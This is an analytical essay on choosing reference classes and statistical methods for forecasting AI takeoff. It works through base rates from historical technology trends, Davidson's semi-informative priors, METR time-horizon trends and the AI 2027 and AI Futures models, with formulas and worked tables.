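A specification curve gives a spread of base rates, but a forecaster needs one probability for AI. The share of specifications that support a claim can't be used as the probability that the claim is true, because the analyst chooses the specifications and can always add more. For example, three of the eight specifications drawn from AI Impacts' data support the claim that fewer than one in five trends jump. AI Impacts found no jump of even a hundred years in product performance, so thresholds of 150, 200 and 500 years would each give another base rate of 0%. Adding them would raise the share from 3 of 8 to 6 of 11 without any new evidence about technology.

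The share of specifications that support a claim also differs from the probability that AI will have a jump. If a hundred specifications all gave a base rate of 15%, all of them would support the claim that jumps are uncommon, but AI would still have a 15% chance of a jump, assuming it resembles the past cases. To get a probability, the forecaster has to choose one class or decide how much weight to give each.

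### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Thorn illustrates the rule in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* with a dachshund called Flint. If we know how often dogs have fleas and how often dachshunds do, we should use the figure for dachshunds to judge whether Flint has them.

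For AI, we could narrow the class from technologies to software, and then to software that can take over the research that improves it, but that last class contains no completed cases. How much we have to widen it again depends on what we count as a reliable estimate. If the true rate of jumps is 10%, we need 36 cases to get a standard error of 5 percentage points. AI Impacts' whole collection has 38 trends, so almost any subset of it would be too small to meet even this modest standard.

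The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed using the statistic for a broader class when the range known for a narrower class contains it. Suppose 25% of Californians have a degree, and all we know about southern Californians is that between 10% and 40% of them do. Kyburg would apply the 25% to a southern Californian. In AI Impacts' data, the 95% interval for the share of product performance trends with a jump of ten years or more is 4% to 78%. For all 38 trends, the interval is roughly 36% to 69%, which lies inside the wider one. Under Kyburg's rule, we would therefore use the figure for all the trends, even if we have good reason to think that product performance behaves differently.

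When two classes overlap and neither contains the other, Reichenbach's rule gives no answer, and he advised making no judgement. In another of Thorn's examples, 60% of small-breed dogs live at least twelve years but only 40% of boarhounds do, and Flint, a dog, belongs to both classes. Thorn thinks we can reasonably say that Flint's chance of living that long is between 40% and 60%.

AI is in a similar position, since it comes from a crowded research field and may also be a new kind of intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of technologies from crowded fields jump and 60% of new kinds of intelligence do. An interval from 5% to 60% would avoid false precision but be too wide to be much use. The true rate for technologies with both features could even lie outside it, because the features might have an effect together that neither has alone. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the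 Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010) describes the general problem of combining conflicting classes as unsolved.

A narrow class can also be rigged. The class of Flint and every dachshund that died before twelve is narrower than the class of all dachshunds, and it puts his chance of reaching twelve close to zero. Adding AI to a list of inventions that people remember for their suddenness creates a class with much the same defect. Reichenbach's rule doesn't exclude such classes, so anyone using it needs a separate account of which classes are legitimate.

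### Choosing by fit and simplicity

Courts also have to choose reference classes. Suppose a woman who developed cancer after a chemical spill sues and must show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers will compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, while the other side will point out that she smokes. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng 2009) proposed settling such disputes with the methods statisticians use to choose between models. Like a model, a reference class can fit the data too closely and treat noise as a pattern, or be too broad and miss a real one.

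Akaike's information criterion, one of the formulas Cheng recommends, balances these two errors:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here k is the number of rates we have to estimate, and L is the probability of the observed data given the best estimates. A lower score is better. We can apply the formula to AI Impacts' 38 trends by asking which grouping best predicts whether a trend has a jump of ten years or more:

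| Grouping | Rates to estimate | Misfit (−2 ln L) | Penalty (2k) | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trends together | 1 | 52.6 | 2 | 54.6 |
| Features and everything else | 2 | 43.5 | 4 | 47.5 |
| Four types of metric | 4 | 40.2 | 8 | 48.2 |
| Every trend in a class of its own | 38 | 0 | 76 | 76.0 |

The formula works as Cheng intended. It rules out both the class of one, which fits perfectly but predicts nothing, and lumping everything together. Separating features from everything else does best, slightly ahead of using all four types.

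But the winning grouping has an unfair advantage, because it was already clear that nearly all the jumps in these data were in features. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* warns that criteria like Akaike's cannot correct for overfitting when analysts' knowledge of the data has influenced how they design the models, or when they include too many models without good reason. Model selection is therefore as vulnerable to forking paths as significance testing is.

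The table also doesn't show where AI belongs, because it compares ways of sorting technologies whose histories we know, and there has been no AI takeoff to include. Cheng acknowledges that the method can only find the better of the proposed classes. That is enough for a court, which has to decide between two parties, but a forecaster also needs to know whether the better class is good enough to rely on.

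Franklin suggests a simpler method: find which features correlate with the outcome, then use the class of cases that share all of them. For takeoff, the relevant features might include a crowded field, large rewards and a technology's ability to take over its own research. No past technology has all three, so the problem of conflicting classes remains.

### Why a large number of predictions helps

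The problem is easier for people who make thousands of predictions. Suppose a hospital has two models that estimate each patient's chance of being readmitted within twelve weeks. Both models' average predictions match the readmission rate in every reference class the hospital has checked, but the models often disagree about individual patients.

Roth and Tolbert explain how the hospital can use these disagreements. It puts patients in one group if the first model gives them a much higher chance than the second does, and in another if it gives them a much lower chance. If the models disagree often, at least one group will be large. The models' average predictions for that group differ, so at least one model must be wrong about how many of its patients return. The hospital checks how many did, corrects the model that is wrong, and repeats. Each correction reduces that model's squared error,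 which can't fall below zero, so the process ends with two models that rarely disagree by much.

In Roth and Tolbert's example, about 34,000 data points are enough to bring two fairly accurate models within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. For AI Impacts' 38 trends, the same formula guarantees agreement only to within about 35 points on 65% of cases. The formula leaves out constant factors, so these figures are rough.

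Collecting more histories wouldn't solve the problem for takeoff. Two models could make the same predictions for 95% of technologies and still make different ones for AI. Christiano and Yudkowsky could use the procedure on forecasts for hundreds of AI benchmarks to find out whose model of benchmarks needed correcting, but they would still have to argue about whether takeoff will resemble progress on benchmarks.

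### Averaging the classes

If no rule picks out a single class, a forecaster can use several. The simplest way to combine them is a linear pool, which is a weighted average:

$$p = \sum_i w_i\, p_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $p_i$ is the base rate in class i and $w_i$ is its weight. Take the two invented rates from before, 5% for crowded fields and 60% for new kinds of intelligence, and add a rate of 20% for technologies in general. With weights of 60% on crowded fields, 30% on technologies in general and 10% on new kinds of intelligence, the pooled estimate is 15%. Changing the weights to 20%, 30% and 50%, in the same order, raises it to 37%. A forecaster can therefore report every class and still steer the answer by choosing the weights.

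Equal weights don't avoid this, because the result depends on how we divide the classes. Equal weights on these three classes give 28%. If someone splits the class of new kinds of intelligence into new species and new designers, each with a rate of 60%, the pooled rate rises to 36%.

Partial pooling deals with a different problem, which is that small classes have unreliable base rates. It pulls each class's rate towards the overall mean, and pulls hardest on the classes with the fewest cases. If a class has $x_i$ jumps in $n_i$ cases and the overall mean is μ, the adjusted rate is

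$$\hat p_i = \frac{x_i + s\mu}{n_i + s}$$

where s sets the strength of the pull. It is as if we had observed s extra cases in every class, all with the average rate. For jumps of ten years or more in AI Impacts' data, the overall mean is 53%, and the adjustment works like this:

| Type of metric | Raw rate | Adjusted, s = 2 | Adjusted, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 81% (13 of 16) | 78% | 70% |
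| Technical feature | 50% (4 of 8) | 51% | 51% |
| Product performance | 33% (2 of 6) | 38% | 45% |
| All other types | 13% (1 of 8) | 21% | 35% |

This is better than Kyburg's rule because the performance trends keep some influence on their own rate. If the four types really differ a lot, s should be small. The data suggest s is about 2, though four types are too few to estimate it well.

If we treat AI takeoff as a new class with no cases, partial pooling gives it the overall mean of 53%, which is probably too high because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. Partial pooling can steady the rates of small classes, but it provides little information about a class with no cases. With s = 2, it implies that the true rate of such a class is almost equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

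### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The closest worked precedent is a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Davidson wanted to know what someone should believe about the arrival of AGI if they knew how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that nobody had built AGI yet, but nothing about what AI could do.

One standard answer is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts as if we had already seen one success and one failure. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a 1 in 66 chance for the following year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejected this because the rule also implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year. He instead set the chance in the first year at 1 in N. In his preferred version, after n years without success, the chance of success within the next T years is

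$$\frac{T}{N + n + T - 1}$$

With N = 300, the 64 years to 2020 and the 16 years to 2036 give a probability of 16/379, or about 4%. With N = 2, the formula gives Laplace's 20%.

Davidson used four reference classes to choose N:

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | How informative Davidson thought it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1 in 3,000, perhaps 1 in 300 or 1 in 50 | Most |
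| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, or below 1 in 300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

The mathematical conjectures had the best data but seemed the least like AGI. Davidson combined the classes without a formula. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300, and said that another person could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

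Davidson then accounted for the growing effort going into AI. Counting each 1% increase in total research effort as one attempt, instead of each year, raises the chance of AGI by 2036 to 8%. Counting each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system raises it to 15%. He gave each of the three versions a weight of 30%, and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI will never arrive. After adjusting these weights for the lack of AGI so far, he reached about 8% by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%, and he said he had set the weights by intuition.

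When we adjust the weights because AGI has not yet arrived, a more optimistic starting assumption can lead to a lower forecast. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and an 80% chance that Laplace's rule is right. By 2020, the chance that AGI is impossible has risen above 90%, because Laplace's rule made AGI likely long before then, and the forecast chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 2%. If we replace Laplace's rule with a less optimistic rule that gives AGI a 1 in 100 chance in the first year, the forecast is 6.3%.

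Each year without AGI is evidence against the reference classes that predicted an early arrival. But it is almost no evidence about whether AI will later go from human level to far beyond it in weeks or in decades, so a takeoff forecaster can't use it to reweight reference classes. Davidson's 8% is also about when AGI will arrive, not how fast takeoff will be.

In a discussion of *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, Davidson said that knowing nobody had built AGI might have affected his range for the first-year chance. If so, he counted the same evidence twice, and his estimate was too low. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines”* objected that the idea of a first attempt with a sensible probability of success is useless. Davidson holds that the framework doesn't require research to be literally a series of attempts, and that the result depends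 mainly on the inputs.

Many recent forecasts of arrival are much earlier, though they define the event differently. In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when AI will be so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. Their medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, assuming companies go as fast as they can. Each chose their own weights for three forecasting methods, but the methods gave similar dates, so the weights mattered little.

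Other experts expect a longer wait. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that a Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a median of 2050. The panel used a strict definition, which required AI to outperform the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost.

Davidson intended the 8% as a starting point that other evidence could change. Many forecasters now give far more weight to evidence about AI itself than to the reference classes, and the same could be true for takeoff.

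### How much history should count

We can represent this choice with a relevance weight, r:

$$p = r\,h + (1-r)\,q$$

Here h is the chance of a jump estimated from history, after any pooling, and q is the chance estimated from a specific model of how AI works. Setting r to 1 treats AI as just another technology, and setting it to 0 treats history as irrelevant to AI. Bensinger's objection about bridges was in effect an argument for a low r.

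Sempere's list of 50 technologies gave a base rate of 24% for big discontinuities, or 8% by his stricter estimate. Suppose a model of AI that can improve itself gives a 60% chance of a jump. The combined forecast is then:

| | r = 0.8 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History gives 8% | 18% | 34% | 50% |
| History gives 24% | 31% | 42% | 53% |

Tripling the historical rate raises the forecast by at most 13 points, and by only 3 points when the relevance weight r is 0.2. Lowering r from 0.8 to 0.2 raises it by 22 or 31 points. Two forecasters who agree on every case, metric and threshold could therefore still reach very different forecasts by choosing different values of r. The choice of r matters less when the model and history roughly agree. If the model gave 16% instead of 60%, the forecast would stay between 8% and 24% for any value of r.

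Sempere's forecast depended heavily on his adjustment for AI, which he admits was unprincipled. He raised the chance of a large, robust discontinuity from about 10% to 30%, and the yearly rate if there is one from 1% to 2%. Together, these changes raised the chance of a discontinuity over ten years from about 1% to about 5.5%, a nearly sixfold increase. By comparison, choosing the broader definition of a discontinuity would have tripled the base rate.

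Readers also can't work out from the 30% what Sempere believed about AI. He might have given history and a model equal weight and thought a jump 50% likely on the model, or given history a weight of 78% and thought a jump certain on the model. He mentioned, as one consideration, that GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity for language models. A reader replied that GPT-3 looked like continuous progress, because its developers had scaled up earlier models and the established trend had held. If Sempere had stated r and q separately, he and the reader could have discussed how much that objection should change the 30%.

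The recent record of AI forecasts gives some guidance on weighting reference classes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it too, but by less. The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project had tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so Todd's result is a reason to give histories of slow change less weight when forecasting the pace of AI. It is weaker evidence about takeoff, because progress can be faster than people expected without being abrupt.

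## Whether AI trends and causal models avoid the choice

A forecaster could set the relevance weight to zero and ignore the history of other technologies. AI now has its own record, so people can extend its trends, and some have built causal models of how AI might speed up AI research. These approaches don't need a list of past inventions, but they involve other choices, which analysts usually make after seeing much of the data.

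### GPT-3 and perplexity

One choice is what to measure. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, was more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. Researchers often compare such models by perplexity, which measures how well they predict text. A perplexity of 20 means a model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely words. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

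A few months before GPT-3 appeared, Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI had reported that loss falls smoothly as computing power grows. GPT-3 stayed close to such a curve. Its developers fitted

$$L = 2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

where L is the loss and C is the computing power that went into training. On this curve, a hundred times as much computing power lowers the loss by about 20%. GPT-3 was therefore not a jump relative to inputs, though OpenAI had increased those inputs very quickly.

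GPT-3's arithmetic looked like it improved much more abruptly with model size. The second-largest version added two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time and got harder sums right less than 10% of the time. The full model almost always added two-digit numbers correctly, and it got three-digit sums right about 80% of the time. Sempere, who thought GPT-3 might be a discontinuity, and the reader who told him it continued a trend could both have been right.

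### "Emergent" abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of cases like this. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p¹⁰:

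| Chance of getting each symbol right | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 3% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

The score stays near zero while the model improves substantially, then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong symbols instead, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

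Later work suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on several tests, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even under scoring that gave partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that some of these thresholds are predictable. They gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to forecast whether models with up to four times the computing power could do it.

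Both ways of scoring arithmetic are legitimate. An accountant needs the whole sum to be right, while a forecaster may prefer a measure that shows early progress. But a smooth measure helps a forecaster only if they pick it beforehand. Loss meets this condition because Kaplan's team had published its curves before GPT-3, but Schaeffer and colleagues chose to count wrong symbols after the jumps had become famous. Google DeepMind relies on continuity in its 2025 safety plan but concedes there that people may pick smooth metrics in hindsight. Yudkowsky had raised the same suspicion about measuring Go programs in stones.

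### When perplexity speeds up and other measures don't

By late 2026, the pattern across the two kinds of measure had reversed. OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. These losses had recently begun to fall faster than their earlier trend, while two indices of general capability showed no such break.

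These indices combine many tests into one scale. Ho and colleagues described the method behind one of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index, in "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (December 2025). They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

$$\sigma\big(a_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $a_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. Because the tests overlap, the method can compare models that never took the same one.

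Kaplan, now chief scientist at Anthropic, responded to OpenAI with his own company's loss curve. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures, using Anthropic's version of the capability index:

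| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, hypothesizes that the more recent mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing a long answer, which perplexity doesn't capture. Someone can still make AI progress look smooth by citing perplexity for 2020 and capability indices for 2026, or make it look jumpy by swapping the two measures.

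### An exponential or a sigmoid

METR's time horizon is probably the most widely used measure of AI progress. Researchers time human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, then find the task length at which a given AI succeeds half the time. In 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The forecast depends on which years the trend line covers. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. If horizons doubled every seven months, the best model at the end of 2026 would reach about 18 hours. If they doubled every four months, as they seemed to have done since 2024, it would reach about 48 hours.

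The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to 15 leading models up to November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and then levels off. Its typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. In their fit, growth began to slow on 6 June 2025.

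The comparison favours the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Their curve has an extra parameter, and they judged both curves on the same data used to fit them. They also measured errors in minutes, which gives the newest models the most weight, whereas METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives every doubling equal weight. A curve that misses GPT-5's 137-minute horizon by 10% is off by 14 minutes, while one that overestimates GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds tenfold is off by less than a minute.

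METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also cautions that when data cover only the early part of a sigmoid, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

This sigmoid soon failed. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling when growth begins to slow. GPT-5 came out two months after that point, when the curve was already more than halfway up, so the ceiling could hardly be above four and a half hours. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, but the bottom of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, was still above that ceiling.

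Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for basic ability and one for the reasoning that developers began to train into AI systems in 2024. Its forecast stayed close to METR's until July 2026 and then levelled off. In this model, improvements in reasoning would start to slow in June 2026, and all later improvements in reasoning together would less than double the horizon.

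In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks and found no sign of levelling off. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement. METR staff thought none of the evaluations that the models designed were useful.

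The reasoning behind the two-sigmoid model holds even if its forecast is wrong. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered sigmoids can keep growing rapidly until the last one levels off. So an exponential trend may consist of separate breakthroughs, each arriving as the previous one runs out. To extend the trend, a forecaster has to estimate how often breakthroughs arrive, which again means deciding which past ones to count.

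### What counts as an hour

The scale on which the time horizon is measured is also a choice. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, models had to improve faster after passing 30 minutes to keep the same doubling time, and a straight line on METR's chart conceals that acceleration.

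Some choices matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different treatments of the human completion times, which METR had taken as exact. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have recruited stronger experts for the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time and that ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

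Changing the tasks makes a much bigger difference. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark results with figures OpenAI and Google released about AI's work inside the companies. For an 80% success rate, a benchmark-based estimate put the best model's horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly since June than the benchmark trend would predict.

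Critics have suggested that some of the internal tasks were impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. Scores on them may therefore improve faster than useful work does, a gap similar to the one between features and performance in AI Impacts' data.

### The curve behind *AI 2027*

Causal models are meant to explain a trend as well as extend it. The best-known forecast of this kind, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. It described AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent within about a year. It was based on separate models of timelines (when AI would surpass the best human programmers) and takeoff (how fast it would improve afterwards).

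One version of the timelines model started from METR's horizons at an 80% success rate. The forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, put about 40% of their probability on exponential growth and 40% on a faster curve in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

$$T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

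months. However large n becomes, the total never exceeds $T_0/\alpha$. The central values were 4.5 months and 10%, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

Jurkovic thought that a horizon of 1.5 months would be enough for superhuman coding, while Lifland chose 10 years. Starting from the model's 15 minutes, and ignoring any help from AI research assistants, the formula gives these waiting times in months:

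| Each doubling is shorter by | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

The disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic about what superhuman coding requires makes a difference of 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but only 8 months with the 10% reduction. With the reduction, the result depends largely on the shape of the curve rather than on their judgement.

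A computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the model along these lines in June 2025. The date at which the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on where it starts. One reader had cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median date of 2035. Yet the forecasters had treated the 10% as certain. Titotal also fitted two different faster-than-exponential curves to METR's data, and they matched it almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

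Even the supposedly exponential version grew faster than exponentially, because the model separately assumed that AI was speeding up research. Titotal applied this assumption to earlier years and found that it implied progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

Lifland accepted several of these points. He withdrew one argument for the faster curve, agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's output, and added uncertainty about the 10% in a revised version. He and Kokotajlo still defend faster-than-exponential growth, arguing that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. Titotal doubted that even a very powerful AI would need an infinite horizon. Even if the horizon does become infinite, their argument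 doesn't show when growth will depart from the exponential or how sharply.

### One parameter in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues replaced these models with the AI Futures Model, which represents computing power, coding and research separately. Their median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, which they attributed more to better modelling than to new evidence. The largest single change was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding.

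The new model still has a setting for how much easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, the model predicts coding automation in 2029 if doublings get easier and in 2034 if they don't. But if doublings stay equally hard and the current doubling time is about four months, it predicts 2030. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in August 2026 that disagreement about this setting can produce vastly different predictions. They added two other ways to set the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue.

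The same setting seemed to affect takeoff. A reader noticed that superintelligence came 2.7 years after coding automation when each doubling took 90% as long as the last, and more than 4 years after it when all doublings took equally long. A member of the team traced the difference to takeoff starting later. When he made each doubling only 1% easier than the last, coding automation arrived in January 2040 and takeoff lasted four years and two months. When he restored that setting and lengthened the current doubling time instead, coding automation arrived a month earlier and takeoff lasted just as long. Either change delays takeoff until a period when computing power grows more slowly in the model.

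### What drives takeoff in the model

In the AI Futures Model, takeoff depends mainly on research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Better taste produces better AI, which has better taste, but new ideas also become harder to find. If m measures how quickly taste improves as AI improves, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder, then improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take

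$$b = 2^{\beta/m - 1}$$

times as long as the previous one. Lifland's central values are β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, so b is about 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer. If m were 27% higher, doublings would stop slowing down. If it were higher still, they would speed up.

The takeoff model in *AI 2027* used a b of about 0.7. If the first doubling took a year, five doublings would take 2.8 years at that value but 7.4 years at 1.2, before counting growth in computing power. In the new model, b is below 1 in 38% of simulations and 0.7 or less in 17%. Lifland then adjusted for things the model leaves out, such as AI improving chip production. This raised his probability of superintelligence within three years of coding automation from 43% to 60%.

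To estimate how quickly research taste improves, the team used a reference class: data on how fast AI has passed through the human range on other measures. Chess programs took decades to go from weak amateurs to world champions, while image classifiers covered a comparable range in a few years. A forecaster who thinks research taste is more like chess will choose a lower m and get a slower takeoff. The causal model still requires this choice, though it makes the choice easier to find and change.

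### Whether progress is accelerating

The rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index nearly doubled in 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. AI probably wasn't doing enough research then to explain this. Progress more likely sped up because companies had begun spending heavily on reinforcement learning, and that boost would be temporary if they couldn't keep increasing the spending at the same rate.

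It was harder to tell whether progress sped up again in early 2026. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. The 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

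Better evidence came in November, when METR examined Anthropic from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

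Even the published data allow more than one reading. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user replotted METR's graph with different sets of models. METR had argued against the idea that Claude Mythos, a larger type of model than Anthropic's earlier ones, marked a single jump with no lasting acceleration. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. A steady doubling of pace would suggest that AI progress is speeding itself up, while a jump to a larger model might happen only once. Too few models have come out since the change to tell how much of each there was.

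The acceleration METR reported is also relative to time, so it could still fit DeepMind's assumption of continuity relative to inputs.

### Predictions that can fail

Forecasts based on AI's own record have a clear advantage over historical analogues because events can prove them wrong within months. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, after Opus 4.6, she already thought this was much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

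*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions for its authors to grade them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They also had to choose how to combine the predictions. Before the revision, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and taking the median gave 84%.

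The forecasts have moved in both directions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because he shortened his estimate of the doubling time and lowered the time horizon he thought coding automation would require from three years to one year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. They read METR's estimate as showing that AI's speedup of progress was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

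These revisions are mostly about timelines. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he expected little new evidence about takeoff over the following year, and that disputes about how to model it mattered more than particular parameter values. METR's estimate has since provided some evidence, because it suggests how much AI can speed up research while people are still involved. But it doesn't show how quickly research will get harder once AI does all of it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups test the assumptions of influential takeoff models and compare their predictions with events. For the AI Futures Model, these groups could start by estimating m separately from chess, image recognition and coding, and publishing the takeoff forecast that each estimate implies.
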